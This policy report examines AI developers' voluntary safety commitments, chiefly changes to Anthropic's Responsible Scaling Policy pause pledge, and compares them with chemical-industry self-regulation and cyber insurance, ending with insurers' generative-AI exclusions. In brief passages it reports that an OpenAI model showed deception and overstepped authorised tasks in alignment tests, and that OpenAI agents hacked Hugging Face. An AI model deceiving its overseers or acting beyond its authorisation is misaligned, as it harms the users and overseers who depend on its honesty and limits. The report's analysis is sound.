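The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, and this affects what it counts as safe conduct. One indicator covers how a company engages with proposed safety laws, and another covers whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The review panel includes the head of Encode, which advocates AI regulation. Reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential.

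The index is more useful for its findings about the companies' own documents, which anyone can read. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, although all four had signed the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competitors. All four also once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

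Even a framework that still contains strict rules may give nobody the power to enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release that executives wanted. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding about deployment when a model crosses one.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can follow what happened to its pledge. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

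The policy did lead to some real work. To meet the third level's rules on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed more accurate classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. It put the third level into effect in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. As Anthropic had hoped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

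Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules around the time they would have applied. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained, reasonably, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it put the third level into effect, it decided that the level's security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public version of the model.

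Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its new risk reports are due every three to six months. It will also grade itself on its new safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments".

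It still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
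| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a careless competitor that is close behind. Yet Anthropic gave that situation as its main reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

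Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give governments and other companies a clear signal to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

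Anthropic decided against defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, because that would defeat the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for changing the promise openly. But its reasons for the change show why such a promise is hard to rely on. When a safeguard is harder to build, a pledge to wait for it matters more but is also harder for the company to keep.

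Some people defend the change by arguing that the pledge was never as firm as it seemed. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post published on the day of the change, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

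The critics include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that companies have abandoned commitments to release systems only with suitable safeguards, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which still requires the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge.

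Nothing in Anthropic's published record shows that it ever reached the point where the pledge required a pause. So it did not break the promise, but withdrew it before having to act on it. A government that had decided against a law because Anthropic had promised to pause would still be in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken the promise.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April, it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Other changes loosened its commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it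 now promises this for at least 200 employees and shows the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of the information as reasons for the change.

The July version also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for overall progress to double, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A model would not cross it just because progress would have been much slower without AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR's measure is narrower than the policy's and uses a different baseline, so the estimate does not prove that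 Anthropic has crossed its threshold. But the question is close, and Anthropic is judging it for its own models, using a definition it rewrote in April and again in July.

Anthropic has met some of the softer goals that replaced the pledge. One goal it set itself was to be able, by January 2027, to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company judged that it had met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, whose results it compared with those of bounty programmes that ran from April to September.

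### When companies held back

Companies also sometimes give something up for safety when no published promise clearly requires it. In autumn 2026 three developers did so within about two months.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up a finished product and some weeks of sales while its rivals were releasing new models.

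OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and the US government had restricted one of its models that summer. Customers would have disliked the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a business does not want an agent that deceives it or acts without authorisation. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would do so over dangers that customers would not notice.

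The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot later let anyone download the weights. A developer cannot monitor or block what people do with a model on their own computers, so changing what the model learns is one of the few safeguards that can remain in the downloaded copy.

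The lower score put Moonshot at a real disadvantage, because customers compare models by their test results and many of them want help defending their own systems. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the possible improvement and still released a model much better at hacking than its last one. Someone with the right data could also retrain the model to restore some of the missing ability. It is harder to say what else influenced Moonshot, but fear of being blamed for a major attack, and of how the Chinese or foreign governments would respond, would give any developer in its position a reason to act.

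On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

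Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and said no particular incident had led to it. But Anthropic was under pressure. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. That day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

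Investors did not punish Anthropic that day, as Amodei may have feared they would. Its shares rose by 15.9%, Ortutay reports. Shares can move for many reasons on a single day, but a delay that pleases investors costs a company less than its critics or defenders might assume. Outsiders also cannot easily tell when Anthropic would have started training without the announcement. METR's staff inside the company are better placed to find out, and in January the public will at least learn whether the delay has ended.

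*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, argues that Anthropic's example improves other companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also thinks a company can set an example without leading the race. Amodei agrees, but says a company that is behind has less influence.

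Others object to how little Anthropic gave up. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. A single company could not achieve that by holding back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

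Anthropic also lost a government contract by keeping a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The limits may have helped it recruit staff, but pressure from the Pentagon cannot explain the decision, because the Pentagon was pushing it to drop them. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

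### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Studies of older industries can show how voluntary programmes work over a longer period. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 by launching a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its principles and its codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and transporting chemicals.

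*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether joining Responsible Care made companies cleaner. It followed thousands of American plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions figures that federal law required them to report. It adjusted for how toxic each chemical was and compared each plant's emissions with what would be expected for its size and line of business. The study found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

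The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to cut its pollution. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from this, and King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to take part. Supporters had hoped that shared standards and pressure from other members would be enough without penalties. The members were not a random sample of the industry, so other differences between members and non-members may explain part of the result, but the result is hard to read as a success.

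Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, the Frontier Model Forum cannot fine its members. In the study of the White House commitments, the Forum's six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. That looks better than the chemical industry's result, though the six might have scored just as well without the Forum. Four of them founded it in the same month as the first White House commitments, and all six are large developers with staff to write safety documents.

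King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their emissions, but Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish. To repeat the chemical study for AI, researchers would need every developer's figures on problems such as security breaches and successful jailbreaks, and companies still keep most such figures confidential.

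## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

A company can hide a security failure from the public, but it has to tell its insurer to get a claim paid. Many officials therefore expected cyber insurers to collect data that nobody else had, learn which precautions worked, and charge companies less for taking them. Supporters of AI insurance now hope for much the same.

### From breach notices to cyber policies

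In 1997 the American insurer AIG began selling a policy for the risks of online commerce. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, and companies certified by the National Computer Security Association paid 25% less, according to a book summary by getAbstract. AIG had very little data on losses, so it could not have known whether certified companies were 25% safer. Woods and Moore's *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* recounts that in 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy such insurance, and that insurers would offer discounts for replacing an insecure Windows system with a more secure version of Linux.

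The cyber insurance market grew largely because of a disclosure law. In 2002, after a breach at a state data centre exposed information about thousands of public employees, California passed the first American breach notification law, which required companies to report breaches of Californians' personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, so companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. In a 2015 survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, the average company with a breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. From the start, insurers could save as much money by reducing their customers' exposure to lawsuits as by preventing breaches.

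In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss why the cyber insurance market was not growing faster. American companies were then paying less than $1 billion a year in cyber insurance premiums. The department hoped that insurers would do for computer security what they had done for fire safety. Insurers would see from their claims which controls worked and could update their requirements at each annual renewal, while the government might take years to pass one regulation.

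### How a cyber underwriter decides

An underwriter usually starts with a questionnaire about what data the company holds, what attacks it has suffered and what protections it uses, such as firewalls, encryption and backups. According to *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024), insurers may follow up with interviews, site visits, audits or automated scans, but the premium from a small business often doesn't justify the expense.

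A scan checks the company's systems from the internet. It can find a server that lacks a security update or a remote login page that anyone can reach, so the insurer does not have to rely only on what the company reports. But it cannot show whether the company has ever tried to restore its files from its backups. The underwriter then sets the conditions and the price.

Many American insurers have to file their policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas with state regulators, so outsiders can read them. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. They found 69 different pricing schedules:

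- 19 charged a flat rate, although four of these also sorted customers into broad hazard groups
- 11 adjusted a base rate for things like the company's size, industry and past claims, but not its security
- 39 also adjusted the price for the company's answers about security

In a presentation of the same research, Romanosky and colleagues describe an insurer that set a flat rate for small businesses by assuming each had a 0.20% chance per year of an attack costing $49,800. The expected loss was $99.60 per customer, and the insurer charged $153, leaving 35% of the premium for profit.

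The other schedules multiply a base rate by a series of factors. The table applies some of the presentation's factors, which may come from more than one insurer, to a hospital with $200 million in assets that wants $5 million of cover.

| Step | Factor | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for $1 million of cover | | $7,000 |
| Increase cover to $5 million | × 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Adjust for health care | × 1.20 | $25,091 |
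| If the hospital has a security policy and reviews it every year | × 0.80 to 0.90 | $20,073 to $22,582 |
| If it has no security policy | × 1.10 to 1.20 | $27,600 to $30,109 |

The hospital can save between about $5,000 and $10,000 a year by having a security policy. Full formulas include several more factors like this, such as technical infrastructure and payment cards, so the price difference between a good applicant and a bad one could be much larger. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most cyber insurers simply price by revenue and industry. The filings only partly support this claim, since 39 of the 69 schedules took security into account.

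However, the hospital gets this discount for having a document. Romanosky and colleagues found the same weakness in the 34 questionnaires they studied. Insurers mostly asked whether a company had a policy on something, not what the policy contained. The questionnaires covered 118 topics in total, and a typical questionnaire had 26 questions, but only one asked how much the company spent on security.

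The insurers also had little basis for their prices. In 56 of the filings, they explained to regulators how they had set them. Some had copied their competitors. On the slides, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase one insurer's account of studying its competitors' rates as "We're using someone else's guess." Another insurer used ten years of claims against fiduciaries, people who manage money on behalf of others, to estimate how its losses would grow. Another had received no claims in three years.

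### Why insurers demanded so little

Insurers sell many of the largest cyber policies outside the system of state filings. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, which insures companies around the world. The underwriters gave discounts for good security overall but could not work out the value of any single control. One said it was "not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Large customers often met a group of underwriters instead of filling in the form and did not answer every question.

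An insurer that asked harder questions could lose business, because brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the least demanding application process. Brokers find cover for customers and usually earn a percentage of the premium. Woods and Moore contrast this with the payment card industry, where card companies wrote a common security standard and can stop a shop that breaks it from taking cards. Insurers would probably have violated competition law if they had agreed to enforce a joint standard.

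Even a perfectly accurate discount might not persuade a company to buy much security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. Suppose a control would reduce a company's expected losses by $100,000 a year. At that rate, the insurer would save $28,000, so it could not afford a larger discount, and the company would save the other $72,000 with or without a discount. A company that won't buy the control to save $72,000 a year may not buy it to save $100,000 either. Woods and Moore compare discounts for controls that a company already has to student discounts on cinema tickets, which hardly persuade anyone to go to university.

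Insurers also rarely refused to pay careless customers. An insurer that often refuses claims will find its policies hard to sell. In one well-known exception, Columbia Casualty denied cover to Cottage Health, a hospital group, because the group had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security updates, contrary to what it had said in its application. Woods and Moore call this the first case of its kind and say many people thought the customer should have negotiated those conditions out of the contract.

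Insurers have done better at helping customers after an attack. All nine underwriters said services such as legal advice and investigation reduced losses. Talesh, a legal scholar whose research Woods and Moore discuss, studied insurers' conferences, webinars and marketing material, and found that customers greatly appreciated this help. But most of this material is what insurers say about themselves, and Talesh left open how much the services are worth.

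Adriko and Nurse compared 68 cyber insurance application forms from 2016 to 2023 with three well-known security standards. The forms covered parts of the standards reasonably well but still left out many recommended controls, especially for governance and for responding to and recovering from attacks. Insurers can check controls in ways other than the form, so the study is better evidence of what they ask small businesses than large ones.

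### NotPetya and silent cyber coverage

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It cost them roughly $10 billion and cost insurers about $3 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

Many NotPetya victims claimed on property policies, which often did not mention cyberattacks. Insurers had collected little or no premium for this "silent" coverage. One property insurer refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a "hostile or war-like action" and that its policy excluded war. The drug company Merck and its insurers settled their dispute over a $1.4 billion claim only in January 2024.

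Trout takes 2017 as evidence that insurers had priced cyber disasters well. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, and he puts the usual target for this loss ratio between 40% and 60%. But American companies were paying only about $2 billion a year for cyber insurance around then, so the insurers paid roughly $650 million for all cyber claims in 2017. NotPetya alone cost insurers $3 billion. Most of that must have been paid under other kinds of policy or by insurers elsewhere. The loss ratio was therefore low partly because other insurers were covering cyber risk they hadn't priced.

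Insurers responded by excluding cyber risks from their ordinary policies and selling cyber cover separately. This at least meant that specialist underwriters handled the risk.

### Ransomware and the rise in premiums

Cyber insurers then faced ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a company's files until it pays. Almost half of the policies Romanosky and colleagues studied excluded extortion or ransom payments, and about a third covered them. Many of those policies were written before such attacks became common, and several of the underwriters at Lloyd's said they had since updated theirs.

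Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims. Until then, competition had been pushing premiums down, and in California they were still falling in 2019.

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic, which hardly anyone had foreseen. Companies sent staff home before securing their remote-work systems, and criminals exploited people's fear and their dependence on official advice, which was easy to fake. The pandemic explains part of the increase, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge from 2019, before it began. Trout and colleagues also think that insurers could have limited the damage by insisting on basic controls earlier.

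Once losses had risen, insurers did insist on some. The two main ones were:

- multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a thief cannot log in with a stolen password alone
- endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for suspicious activity and can help to isolate an infected machine before the attack spreads

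Before premiums rose, several underwriters told Woods and Moore that they hoped the oversupply of insurance would end so that they could ask tougher questions and demand more from customers. When cover became scarce, a customer that refused these demands could no longer easily go to a less demanding insurer. But Adriko and Nurse note that strict requirements can also shut out companies that cannot meet them. These companies then face attacks with neither the controls nor the insurance.

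### What insurers cannot learn from their own claims

An insurer's best chance to learn which security controls work comes after an attack, when specialists investigate how the criminals got in. In the United States, though, lawyers often prevent the insurer from reading their findings.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others to describe what happens after a cyberattack on an insured company. The victim calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically answers. The lawyers recommend an investigation company from the insurer's approved list, and often hire it on the victim's behalf. Lawyers' communications with their clients, and with experts who help them give legal advice, can be legally privileged, which means that the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand to see them.

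Under this arrangement, insurers typically negotiate a discount of about 30% on the investigators' fees, and people who have worked together before waste less time on contracts in a crisis. But it also gives a few law firms a lot of influence. In 2022, one firm was on the lists of 20 of the 24 insurers that the researchers examined.

Courts do not always uphold privilege. In 2019 a hacker stole data on 100 million Capital One customers, and a federal court later ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. Lawyers responded by further limiting what investigators put in writing, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

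*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. Lawyers also often refuse to give insurers any written record of the breach. All three researchers also worked on *Lessons Lost*, and the two papers probably draw on many of the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm each other. But the researchers spoke to people on several sides of the process, and many of the lawyers said they gave this advice.

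An insurer may therefore pay for an investigation and learn the results only by word of mouth. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often don't know which safeguards a customer had in place when it was attacked. Without that information, insurers cannot compare customers that had a safeguard with customers that did not, as the officials in 2012 were counting on them to do.

Lawyers have a sensible reason for their advice. If a report records that the company ignored a security update for six months, customers can use it to prove negligence. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting such reports whether or not a lawyer commissioned them, and in exchange requiring the company to disclose specific evidence about the attack. Trout disagrees with the sceptics on much else, but also thinks only new rules on transparency and liability can solve this problem.

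### Did the new requirements prevent attacks?

Trout replies that the sceptics describe an industry that has since changed. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems all year, and cloud companies that host those systems give insurers information from the inside. If a customer exposes a server in March, the insurer can warn it that month instead of waiting for the next questionnaire. Insurers have also agreed on a few controls to require, which suggests that some precautions remain useful even as criminals adapt. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that better methods exist, but say that many insurers still rely on questionnaires because they fear annoying customers.

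Trout also points out that loss ratios fell back to their earlier levels after 2021. This shows that insurers had recovered, but not that their customers were any safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, for a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and its customers suffer the same attacks, the loss ratio falls to 35%. Insurers did double many premiums, and they also limited coverage. Trout reports that premiums later fell, which is more encouraging, but competition among insurers can lower prices even if the number of attacks stays the same.

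Averages can also hide large differences between insurers. Insurance Services Office (2017) presented early figures from US regulators in which the overall loss ratio was 54%, but individual insurers ranged from 0% to 1,524%. On policies that covered only cyber risk, the ten largest insurers had a loss ratio of 49% and the rest had 83%. The largest insurers may have chosen safer customers, made their customers safer, charged more or been lucky.

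The number of claims is a better measure of security than the loss ratio. At-Bay, a cyber insurer, reported in 2026 that claims had become 7% more frequent in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance*. Its analysis covers more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one customer insured for one year). So attacks were still getting through years after insurers tightened their requirements. The increase might have been larger without those requirements, since criminals were also improving their methods.

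Insurers had much more influence after 2020 than before. Tech Policy Press credits them with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s, but that date does not fit the evidence very well. In filings from 2007 to 2017, insurers asked about multi-factor authentication less often than about basics such as antivirus software and encryption, and Trout and colleagues say the failure to spread such controls early left companies exposed to ransomware.

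Insurers were not the only ones pushing companies to improve their security. A company that watched ransomware shut down a competitor had a strong reason to buy better protection, whatever its insurer said. In the 2010s, governments began to require incident reports from critical industries. Large customers also made demands of their suppliers, sometimes through insurance. In some of the questionnaires Romanosky and colleagues read, insurers asked applicants whether they required their suppliers to carry enough cyber cover. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare similar companies facing similar attacks, only some of which had to adopt a security control to get insurance.

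Trout also argues that premiums can discourage excessive activity even when insurers know nothing about a customer's security. If premiums rise with a company's size or activity, the company pays more as it takes on more risk. But the prices in Romanosky's presentation rose very slowly with size. For $1 million of cover, the base rate was $7,000 for a company with $250 million in assets and $45,000 for one with $100 billion, so a company 400 times the size paid only about six times as much. That increase would not have discouraged companies from growing. An AI insurer could do better by charging for each use of a model, but the charge would have to be a noticeable part of the cost of using it.

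Insurers probably did make some companies adopt multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection sooner, because they could refuse to cover companies without them. There is much less reason to believe that discounts had the same effect, or that insurers learned from their claims which precautions work best. Insurers also gained real influence only after two decades and large losses. An AI insurer that had to wait for a disaster before scrutinizing companies closely would do little to prevent the first one.

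### How AI risk differs from cyber risk

Almost every cyber incident involves an attacker trying to get around the victim's defences. Many AI failures are accidents, such as a chatbot giving the wrong advice. These should be easier to predict, because nobody is looking for new ways to cause them after the old ones are fixed. But criminals also misuse AI models and try to defeat their safeguards. Some of the resulting losses will reach cyber insurers, because the most capable models can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a model that could do this in every major operating system and web browser.

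Companies seldom have to report AI failures, just as they once seldom had to report cyberattacks, so data about AI failures is as scarce as cyberattack data once was. Major cyber insurers did not form a partnership to share their claims data until 2021. Trout and colleagues think insurers could pool AI data more easily, because a figure such as how often a chatbot invents facts reveals no personal information and doesn't help attackers. That is true of most chatbot errors, but a figure for how often a model fails to block dangerous requests could show criminals which model to try first. A company's own error rates could also help people sue it, so lawyers may give AI companies the same advice about written records that they give to victims of hacking.

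AI insurers will also find it harder to specialise. Companies now buy most of their cyber cover in separate policies, but AI losses are so spread out that each underwriter may see only a few.

The technology is also changing faster. A cyber insurer could at least assume that a customer's network would stay much the same during a one-year policy. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves doubles about every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. They also estimate that AI incidents per use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because recorded incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. They warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions, and that the worst incidents have become more serious. An insurer that set its prices by the average incident could therefore lose money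 even as AI became more reliable.

Cyber and AI insurers both face correlated losses, in which one failure leads many customers to file claims at once. Cyber insurers worry about Windows and Amazon's cloud service, which companies in every industry and country use. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, even though no attacker was involved. AI may be at least as concentrated, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models could hurt even deployers that had done everything their insurers asked.

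Some basic precautions may be easy to identify. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. There is no comparable figure for the companies without a breach, which may have lacked such controls just as often. Still, an insurer could require these controls without waiting for years of claims, much as cyber insurers eventually required multi-factor authentication.

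AI insurers' clearest advantage over cyber insurers is in testing. A cyber insurer cannot safely attack a hospital's live network to test it, but an AI insurer can put thousands of difficult questions to a copy of a customer's chatbot in an afternoon and count the mistakes. Such tests can reveal differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age, the results varied dramatically, apparently because some developers had built better safeguards. An insurer could base its price on such results if it repeated the test whenever the customer or its supplier changed the model. But it could not use these tests to learn how likely a model is to cause a disaster that has never happened, because such a failure may not occur in a few thousand trials.

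## What do insurers now demand of companies that use AI?

Most insurers still ask companies very little about AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market and found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI, according to CSIS. In another survey of Lloyd's underwriters, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But only one in five businesses surveyed by Deloitte reported a mature way of governing AI agents, which can act with little human oversight, Trout and colleagues note.

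Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, while a few sell cover to companies that can show their AI works. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

### What the new exclusions remove

Many American insurers use standard policy forms from the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional Verisk exclusions for generative AI took effect, which insurers can attach to a company's general liability cover. The table uses Verisk's descriptions from Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

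| Form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the cover for a company's products and completed work |

Suppose an American hardware retailer's chatbot causes a fire like the one in the Bunnings example, which burned a customer and damaged a neighbour's house. If the retailer's policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse to pay for the injury and the damage. If it includes only CG 40 48, the insurer still has to pay for both, but doesn't have to pay for a libel claim over a false chatbot statement that a competitor committed fraud.

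The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. That definition makes no distinction between a chatbot that answers questions about paint and an agent that moves money between bank accounts.

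The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". It is for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes, and people who manage money for others. It removes claims about:

- using or developing AI, including creating or spreading content with it
- failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI
- the company's policies and procedures on AI
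- breaking a legal duty related to the use of AI

A director sued by shareholders for supervising the company's AI badly would therefore have no cover. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so CSIS warns that the insurer could refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording from other insurers that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

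Courts have not yet settled how broadly such phrases apply, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over them. If an employee uses AI to tidy up a report that contains the employee's own mistake, the insurer and the customer could reasonably disagree about whether the loss arose out of AI.

### How many exclusions are in force?

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. They include large companies such as Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway.

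Estimates of how many filings regulators approved vary widely. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, put approvals at just over 41% and rejections at less than 1% from 1 January to 21 April. The two figures came out within days of each other, so they probably count different things. Insuraviews may have included filings that regulators had not yet decided, since more than half of its total was neither approved nor rejected. Either way, regulators seem to have rejected few filings. Their reasons included overly broad language and missing definitions.

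Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. The Big "I" calls such forms a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may save for its riskiest customers or never use. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July a Verisk vice president who helped write the company's forms told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were using them.

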